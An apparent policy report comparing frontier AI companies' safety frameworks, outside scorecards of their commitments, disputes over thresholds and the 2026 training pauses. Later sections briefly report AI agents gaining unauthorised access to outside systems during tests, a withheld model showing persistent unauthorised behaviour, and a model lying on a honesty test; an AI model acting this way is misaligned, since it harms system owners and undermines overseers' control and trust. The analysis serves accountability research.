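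| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people | Tests of biological ability, which also serve as the indicator for chemical weapons. An internal group advises and the company's leaders decide | High: security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
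| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale" | Comparison with a baseline without generative AI, in set scenarios | Security and safeguards on use, with conditions for halting if they are insufficient |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario, such as a small, low-skilled group carrying out complex laboratory work | Assessment of how much the model adds towards each scenario | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |

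All four companies worry about models that could make a novice dangerous, but they describe the novice's task differently. OpenAI's High level refers to creating a weapon, while Anthropic's first level refers to both creating and deploying one. On a literal reading, a model that helped a novice make a toxin but not spread it would reach OpenAI's level but not Anthropic's. The difference could matter a good deal because an attack has several stages.

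The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from its model with the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic's second level uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's uses one without generative AI. Suppose one novice in 100 could make a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, three in 100 with the best AI of 2023 and four in 100 with a new model. The new model would quadruple the number of novices who could make the weapon by OpenAI's baseline, but raise it by only a third by Anthropic's. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether that increase is meaningful.

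The frameworks differ most in the response they require. If a model could help experts create new weapons, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development, while Anthropic plans to apply its existing kind of protections more widely. Anthropic also has commitments to delay a model, but they now depend partly on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's halt may be short, since it lasts only until OpenAI itself specifies adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and describes stronger safeguards for releasing it.

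The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes but considers its trigger for safeguards too high. xAI uses numerical thresholds, but these commit it to little if a breach requires no action. The index notes that xAI doesn't specify how a breach would lead to safeguards.

Comparisons of company frameworks go out of date quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. One of them revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons (Anthropic, 2026). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was replacing its framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

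### Open weights, chips and applications

Anthropic and OpenAI assume in their frameworks that they will keep control of their models, so they can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut users off. If a company releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it, so none of these safeguards will stop a determined user. The company can try to remove dangerous knowledge before release or keep the weights private, but it can't fix a mistake once the weights are released.

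Neither set of commitments addresses how companies differ on releasing model weights. Ee and O'Brien note that the White House signatories promised to release weights "only when intended" but did not explain how a company should decide. Meta was already publishing some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant. The Seoul companies likewise promised to secure unreleased weights, so an open-weight developer can meet that commitment and then publish them. It would still have to keep the risk below its own threshold, so the choice of threshold matters even more for such a company.

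Five of the six signatories that had published no framework have released models with open weights; the exception is Inflection. This may be a coincidence, since they are also much smaller than Google or Microsoft. But a convincing framework is harder to write for such models, because the usual safeguards stop working once the weights are released.

The commitments fit chip suppliers even less well. Nvidia signed both sets and published a framework, but the Seoul commitments concern only a company's own frontier models. They don't cover which customers receive Nvidia's chips or what those customers train on them, even though supplying chips is the part of its business that matters most to frontier AI.

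The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Companies that mainly sell applications, or smaller models for business use, may have no such model. The promise to publish a framework may be the only one that has much effect on them, and their frameworks tend to cover the risks they know. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Those are sensible concerns for a company that sells to businesses, but they are almost entirely different from the dangers Anthropic has promised to control under the same pledge.

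### Why a broken promise is hard to spot

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions: how a company finds risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

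Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found in any framework on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

These scores describe companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The benchmark also came from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a low score partly means that a company organised its framework differently from how they would have. Cohere's score reflects which risks it chose to cover as well as how vague its framework is. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

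The analysis of the wording is more useful here than the scores. Stelling and colleagues recommend that commitments pair two measurable conditions. For example, a company could promise that if more than 10 percent of novices complete a specified laboratory task with the model's help, its filters will block at least 99 percent of dangerous requests. Anyone who has both results can tell whether the company kept that promise.

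Suppose the company promises "appropriate" safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help. A trial then finds that 12 percent of novices succeed with the model and 8 percent without it. The company can argue that four percentage points is too small a difference to be meaningful, while a critic can reply that the success rate rose by half. More data won't settle the argument, because they disagree about what "meaningful" in the company's promise means.

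Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. It was also often unclear who had the final decision. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could lower theirs without breaking any promise. The wording may soon matter in court as well, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

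Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had completed one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic could identify and report it because the policy set a specific interval instead of only promising regular tests.

### A basis for a standard, or different promises

One can read the frameworks as an early draft of a common standard. Half of them contain all nine of METR's elements, and companies borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew on Meta's framework when setting its own criteria for which risks to track. The combined score of 54 percent is three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting commitments their competitors have already made. A standards body could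 also start from the existing thresholds and safeguards, as it wouldn't have to persuade the leading companies that they need them.

The less hopeful reading is that the common structure makes different promises look alike. Four companies can all have a threshold for biological weapons while disagreeing about who the attacker is, which baseline to use and what must happen once a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic warns that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and concludes that third parties should ideally judge whether a company's arguments are adequate. Members of Responsible Care also shared a structure while setting their own goals, and the main studies found no sign that the programme reduced their emissions.

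Judging by the current texts, the second reading is closer to the truth, because the companies mostly share a set of headings. But the first may be right for some parts of a framework. Governance has the highest combined score, 75 percent, so a standards body could write common rules on who decides and who audits largely by copying existing promises. It would find much less to copy on measures and thresholds, which are part of risk analysis. There, even the best practices of all 12 companies combined score only 39 percent.

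## Scorecards of how AI companies have kept their commitments

Anyone grading companies on the White House commitments first has to supply the measures and thresholds that the text leaves out. Graders have chosen different ones, and their choices affect the results.

### Thirty questions about eight promises

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it met.

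| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Palantir | 11 or 14 | 37% or 47% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The full paper gives an average of 53 percent, which the calculations below use. The abstract of the published version gives 52 percent.

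Wang and colleagues had to add their own criteria to score companies on internal red-teaming. The companies had promised to test their own models "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns", but the pledge doesn't say whether a company must cover every area or how it should show that it has. The researchers required evidence for all three areas and a description that separated internal testing from testing by outsiders. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises but scored zero because it did not show that they covered these areas. A grader who asked only whether the company had red-teamed its own systems would have given it the point.

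Other promises were even vaguer, such as the companies' commitment to "protecting children". Wang and colleagues decided that working with child-protection organisations would count but paying for outside research on abuse material would not. Meta earned the point for its partnerships, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

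Two of the researchers, who had written the criteria together, separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from random scoring. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. Since even two people who shared criteria disagreed this often, the 16 companies are very unlikely to have all read the original pledge in the same way.

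### Silence and poor fit

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence and score zero on them.

The researchers defend the rule by arguing that the companies made their promises publicly and could raise their scores by publishing more. The rule is a fair way to grade openness, but it makes a low score weak evidence of bad conduct. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had signed public agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Other companies may have shared information without announcing it.

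Secrecy matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to tell hackers how they guard their weights, but they can still disclose some information, since at least one company published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators.

The 17 percent average also depends on how Palantir is scored. Palantir mainly sells software and, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models. The paper's introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero. In the detailed tables, it gets full marks because it had no frontier model weights to protect, which raises the average to 23 percent.

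A pledge that doesn't fit a company can raise or lower its score. Palantir received four points for marking AI-generated sound and images, which its main models did not produce. In the detailed tables, seven of its 14 points came from pledges that did not apply to it. It earned the other seven on the 23 indicators that did apply, a score of 30 percent, compared with 47 percent overall.

Wang and colleagues scored Scale AI on Donovan, its own system for military and intelligence work, and found no description of internal red-teaming for it. Scale AI got no credit for the tests it runs on other developers' models before release, which may matter more to safety than anything it does with Donovan.

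### Grades from C+ to F

For its AI Safety Index of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts judge nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, rather than against a particular pledge. The experts used public material, including news reports, and companies' answers to a survey, with a cut-off of 3 June. Each expert gave letter grades and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual experts' grades confidential.

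The table shows the results the Future of Life Institute reported, overall and for two of the six areas. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall | Average points | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
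| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The weakest area was "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control. Even the leading companies did badly in it. The reviewers also criticised the top four companies for weakening earlier promises to halt development.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI models, according to NDTV. Mistral releases open-weight models, so questions about how a company controls access to its models don't apply well to it. But the reviewers also faulted Mistral for weak results on safety benchmarks and for not publishing the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. Meta, which has also released open models, came fourth.

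Mistral may have lost points here too by not responding. The institute said that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had not answered its survey, and these are the four companies at the bottom of the table. The grades don't show whether they lost points for information they could have supplied or whether companies that care less about safety also ignore surveys about it.

### Self-reports on the election accord

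In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Twenty-seven companies eventually signed, including AI developers, social networks and the chip designer Arm. They made eight commitments, such as detecting deceptive content, sharing what they learned and educating the public.

A year later, the Brennan Center, in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met. The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, relied entirely on what companies had reported on three occasions. About 85 percent of the companies gave some information to US Senator Mark Warner, who had written to them. Fewer than half contributed to a progress update on the accord's website, and 12 answered the center's own request. On average, companies addressed about two thirds of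 the commitments across all three.

The center accepted these reports as true because the accord gave outsiders no way to check them. The accord also set no common metrics, so companies chose what to report. The social network X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what they did about it.

*How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the appendix to the review, explains that "not met" also covered cases where a company had provided no information. About two thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report and the rest to companies whose reports skipped a commitment, so none of these ratings shows that a company broke its promise.

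Google's ratings on public education show how much the results depended on the detail companies gave. The center rated Google's reply to Warner "met" because it listed specific actions, such as spending €25 million on media literacy. The center rated the same commitment "partly met" in the update on the accord's website, where Google mentioned only its general support for media literacy.

For its final ratings, the center took each company's best result from the three occasions, which favors companies that reported more than once. Suppose a report has a 50 percent chance of containing enough detail to earn a "met". A company that reports once has a 50 percent chance of earning it, while one that reports three times has an 88 percent chance, even if both do the same work.

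The center handled commitments that did not fit a company more carefully than Wang and colleagues did. It marked a commitment as not applicable when a company's products gave it no reasonable way to comply. Arm, for instance, did not have to write rules for deceptive posts.

### Where the graders agree

Only four companies appear in both Wang and colleagues' study and the July 2026 index, with Google DeepMind standing in for its parent company.

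| Company | White House score, evidence to end of 2024 | Rank | Safety Index, evidence to June 2026 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 1 | C | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 | C+ | 1 |
| Google | 77% | 3 | C | 3 |
| Meta | 67% | 4 | D+ | 4 |

The orders differ only in the top two places, but two random rankings of four companies would match at least this closely one time in six. Anthropic also came first when Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, though that study did not assess conduct. The graders read many of the same company documents, so they could share the same mistakes.

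The two scorecards agree much less about how well the companies are doing. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic full marks for red-teaming, while the index's experts gave both a C+ for risk assessment. These categories overlap but are not identical, and the evidence comes from different years. Even identical rankings would not show which companies had done enough, because judging that requires a common threshold.

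Investors have used ratings like these for longer. Several agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. According to MIT Sloan, an early version of a study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies' ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relationship.

The published version of *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares six ESG rating agencies and divides their disagreement into three parts. Differences in scope, meaning which topics an agency includes, account for 38 percent of it. Differences in measurement, meaning how agencies assess the same topic, account for 56 percent, and differences in the weight they give each topic account for 6 percent.

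Wang and colleagues' data allow a rough version of the same exercise:

- **Scope:** If we leave out the four indicators on marking AI-generated content, the average score falls from 53 to 47 percent.
- **Weights:** Public reporting has seven indicators and outside reporting of flaws has two, so the first counts for more. If every commitment counts equally, the average falls to 49 percent, and Microsoft overtakes Google.
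- **Measurement:** The two scorers disagreed on 24 percent of the scores. If one of them had been stricter in every dispute, their averages would have differed by 24 percentage points.

The last figure is an upper limit, because each scorer was probably stricter in some of the disputes. Still, differences in measurement could change the result most, as they did among the ESG agencies. A government that wanted comparable scores would therefore gain little by fixing the weights if it let each grader decide what counts as adequate testing.

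Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores on specific topics. The same could happen in the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic led in five of the six areas. Anthropic may be better in all five, or some experts may have graded it higher because they thought well of it overall. Outsiders can't test this while the individual grades remain confidential.

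Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings. They argue that a standard would entrench an imperfect measure, let companies manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. This is a good argument against a single official grade for AI companies, but a weaker one against making them disclose the same facts, since graders could still interpret those facts differently.

### Conduct and cause

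These graders mostly read what the companies chose to publish and inspected none of them, whereas INPO's teams watch a nuclear plant's operators at work. A company can therefore raise its score by describing an old practice more clearly, or keep a good score after the practice has lapsed if nobody updates the web page.

Companies can also report activity that provides little evidence of whether they kept a promise. The Brennan Center (2025) published the replies it received, some of which also covered the White House commitments. Google listed signing the Seoul commitments, a newer set of promises, as evidence that it had kept its commitment to share information about risks. It also listed more concrete work, such as contributing to a shared safety benchmark.

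The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what the companies did. Google told the center that its commitments built on work it had begun in 2014. Salesforce earned Wang and colleagues' point for protecting children through its role in a task force that dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed the pledge. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway.

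In the AI Safety Index, the four companies that signed the White House commitments took the top four places and averaged 2.07 points, against 0.64 for the five that didn't sign. This gap is probably largely a selection effect, because the White House approached leading American developers, while four of the five non-signatories are Chinese or French. Different laws may also contribute. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected regulation in China rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

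In Wang and colleagues' study, the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better.

A fairer test would use difference-in-differences to compare how the scores of signatories and similar non-signatories changed after July 2023. Scoring the earlier years would be hard because companies published less about safety then. A researcher who relied on public documents could mistake an increase in publishing for an improvement in conduct.

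## What AI companies did when a commitment became costly

Companies get credit on scorecards for promises that are easy to keep. A harder test is whether a company keeps a promise when doing so would delay a product or let a competitor get ahead.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and the model's limits. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the release with three promises Google had made, none of which set a deadline. Under the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models that "should include the safety evaluations conducted". In a G7 code of conduct of October 2023, and again at Seoul, it had promised to report publicly on what its models can do and where they fall short. At Seoul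 it had also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in its risk assessments, if they do.

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later, according to the campaign group PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental". The card appeared on 16 April, along with a "preview" version of the model. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available. Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

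Whether the card was late depends on which event should have triggered it.

| Event that requires a report | Date | Model card of 16 April |
|---|---|---|
| The public can use the model | 25 March | 22 days late |
| The model leaves its "experimental" stage | 16 April | On time |
| The whole model family is generally available | After 16 April | Early |

The first reading is the most natural, because anyone could use the model from 25 March. The "preview" was hardly a new product, since Google later revised the card and gave the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" to the model it had first described. But the wording of the promises also allows the other two readings. Outsiders could therefore see what Google did but could not prove a breach, as in the earlier example of rivals with private thresholds.

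In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of a "breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timeline and to name its outside testers. In effect, they asked Google to add the criteria that the Seoul text lacked. Google replied that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

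The complaint about outside testing was stronger than the one about lateness. Google's first card did not mention outside testers, and a revision on 28 April mentioned them without naming any. Google had also avoided reporters' direct questions about whether governments were involved. PauseAI considers this an explicit violation of the Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders. But that promise doesn't require an explanation for each model or by a certain date, and Google did name the institute five months after the release.

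OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". The claim was plausible, as Nolan notes that OpenAI's own reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but OpenAI itself decided which of its models its promises covered.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

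Anthropic wrote such a clause before OpenAI did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace it through the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, worries that such clauses make safety decisions "reactive and strategic".

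If OpenAI used its clause openly, an outsider could not call that a breach and could only argue that OpenAI had not met the clause's conditions. Only one of those conditions, the public announcement, is easy to check. Ayobami points out that two companies' tests could give opposite results on similar models. A rival might therefore release a model that it considers safe and OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI could then claim that the clause applied, and the rival could deny it, without either lying.

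### Arguments over thresholds

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, describes three later disputes about the companies' own frameworks. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that tracks changes to these frameworks.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that, by Gallagher's account, barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. This is the clearest candidate for a breach in any of these episodes because nobody disputed the measure or the number, though xAI could still dispute which models the limit covered.

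In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk for cybersecurity. Critics thought this classification required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording of its commitment was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

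In the same month, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model. It later said that it had also done further safety evaluations. If it did, it tested the update but failed to publish the results. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released with its own model card a week later.

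The Midas Project looks for violations, so its list is weak evidence of how often companies keep their promises. But in all three cases, the company interpreted its own rule after it had a product ready to release.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic changed the text of its promise before having to decide whether to keep it. The table compares the company's May 2025 policy with the one that took effect on 24 February 2026.

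| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable | Recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Delay | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", if a model in training needed that level of security | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is ahead, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures |

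The new promise to delay doesn't cover the situation in which competition puts the most pressure on safety, when Anthropic is level with a careless rival. It applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if every close rival is careful. The two promises also cover only models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July its policy stated that it "would strongly consider pausing" in them, but neither statement commits it to do so.

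Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. The strictest level of security in a RAND report, for example, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

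These reasons reflected a worry about free riding. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. But a company that measures its own models has a reason to measure badly if it would lose a lot by admitting that one has reached a threshold.

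The rewrite probably didn't breach Anthropic's own policy, since the company had always been able to revise the document and a clause about rivals had made the old promise conditional. Williams and Freund still criticise Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was firmer than it was. Critics have a better argument under the Seoul pledge, which includes a promise to hold back a model that is too risky. The new policy requires approval from Anthropic's board and an oversight trust if the company judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals' models pose similar dangers. But Anthropic set its own thresholds under the Seoul pledge, so it could reply that the new policy reflects them.

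California's law on safety frameworks was unlikely to hold Anthropic to the old wording either. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate document to comply with it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models and promised to try hard to match rivals' better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but the public still lost the scrutiny that comes with a published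 promise to pause. A company that drops such a promise can expect criticism at that moment, and without one it can release a risky model more quietly.

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators for the AI Safety Index accused all four of their top-graded companies, including Anthropic, of "moving the goalposts" on earlier commitments. The top-graded companies may have drawn this criticism partly because critics can only tell that a company has weakened a commitment if the original was specific.

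### The pauses of 2026

Contrary evidence came in the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. This form of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its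 riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In September OpenAI paused training again after another incident. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), which calls this a rare case of a developer halting a release over safety.

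Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies to verify their safety measures. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety standards. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

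By late October, Fladgate reported, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. But Anthropic had declined to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute before release, which Fladgate describes as a first for a major model. A company that offers to admit evaluators isn't obliged to admit all of them, so it can avoid those it finds inconvenient.

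### What made companies hold back

The best evidence that a published threshold changed a company's conduct comes from before the pauses. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards its policy required, including filters that block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop those filters. That is the company's own account, but it did put the safeguards in place, and they cost money. But they did not require Anthropic to give up a product, and it dropped the promise that might have required that.

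The pauses of 2026 look more like responses to incidents. They came within weeks of the incidents, and both companies stopped or restricted activities related to what had gone wrong. The rule in OpenAI's framework about halting development at the Critical level may have contributed in August, but the incidents and the warning about Astra came too close together for us to separate their effects. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra depended on internal tests, and OpenAI said it had weighed the model's persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. An outsider could not have predicted that decision from a published number.

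Fear of regulation is harder to assess. California's governor ordered work on stronger AI safety laws on 18 September, after the first pauses had begun, while President Trump was dismissing safety warnings as a "hoax". The White House meeting with the heads of the AI companies can't have caused OpenAI to drop its model, because the White House called them in after that decision. But companies can anticipate a political reaction, and a serious incident makes one more likely.

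They also had commercial reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into other people's systems can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Mark Zuckerberg has similarly argued that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, the pauses show that companies will hold back when a failure is visible and traceable to them. The pauses are weaker evidence of how companies would handle dangers such as biological weapons, where the first clear sign of a problem could be a catastrophe.

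### Promises that depend on rivals

A promise that depends on what rivals do gives them a reason not to cheat, as the threat to abandon the pledge does in the five-company example. This works only if each company can tell what the others are doing.

Suppose two companies have strong safeguards, and each promises to keep them as long as the other does. Each company judges the other once a quarter. Without a shared measure, each has a 20 percent chance per judgement of wrongly deciding that the other has become lax and lowering its own safeguards in response. If the errors are independent, the chance that both still have strong safeguards after a year (eight judgements) is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. If a shared measure cut the error rate to 2 percent, the chance would be 0.98⁸, or about 85 percent.

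The level at which a company starts also affects how strong its safeguards end up. Under the old Anthropic policy and OpenAI's clause, a company starts with strong safeguards and may lower them if it finds that a rival is lax. Williams and Freund observe that the new Anthropic policy reverses this for future safeguards: the company starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same. When the evidence about rivals is poor, an honest company will usually stay where it started, so the new policy leaves weaker safeguards in place than the old policy or OpenAI's clause would.

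The second arrangement becomes even harder to trigger as the number of rivals grows, because Anthropic wants strong evidence about all of them. If it has a 70 percent chance of getting such evidence about any one careful rival, it has only a 24 percent chance of getting it about four. So even if all five companies were careful, Anthropic's promise to match the others would probably not take effect.

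Without a shared measure, making commitments conditional on rivals' behavior probably does more harm than good. Such conditions do the least harm when a company must prove that a rival is lax before lowering its own safeguards, but this protection is limited if the company judges its own proof. Embedded evaluators or tests of each other's models could give rivals better evidence. But if an embedded evaluator calls one company's safeguards "strong", a rival learns little unless its own evaluator uses the word in the same way.

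## Efforts to give frontier AI companies common criteria

Frontier AI companies could get common criteria from a government-brokered pledge, a standards body set up by the industry, or a law. Efforts of all three kinds were under way in 2026.

| | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Apparently each company | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires | The company's board has to see that the problem is fixed |
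| Proposed standards body | The body, with industry money and government oversight | The body, before a model's release | Not settled |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts wrote the code, but each company sets its own risk thresholds | Outside evaluators and the European Commission | Fines or withdrawal of the model, under the law behind the code |
| California's law | Each company, in its own safety framework | The state's attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

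### The White House accord

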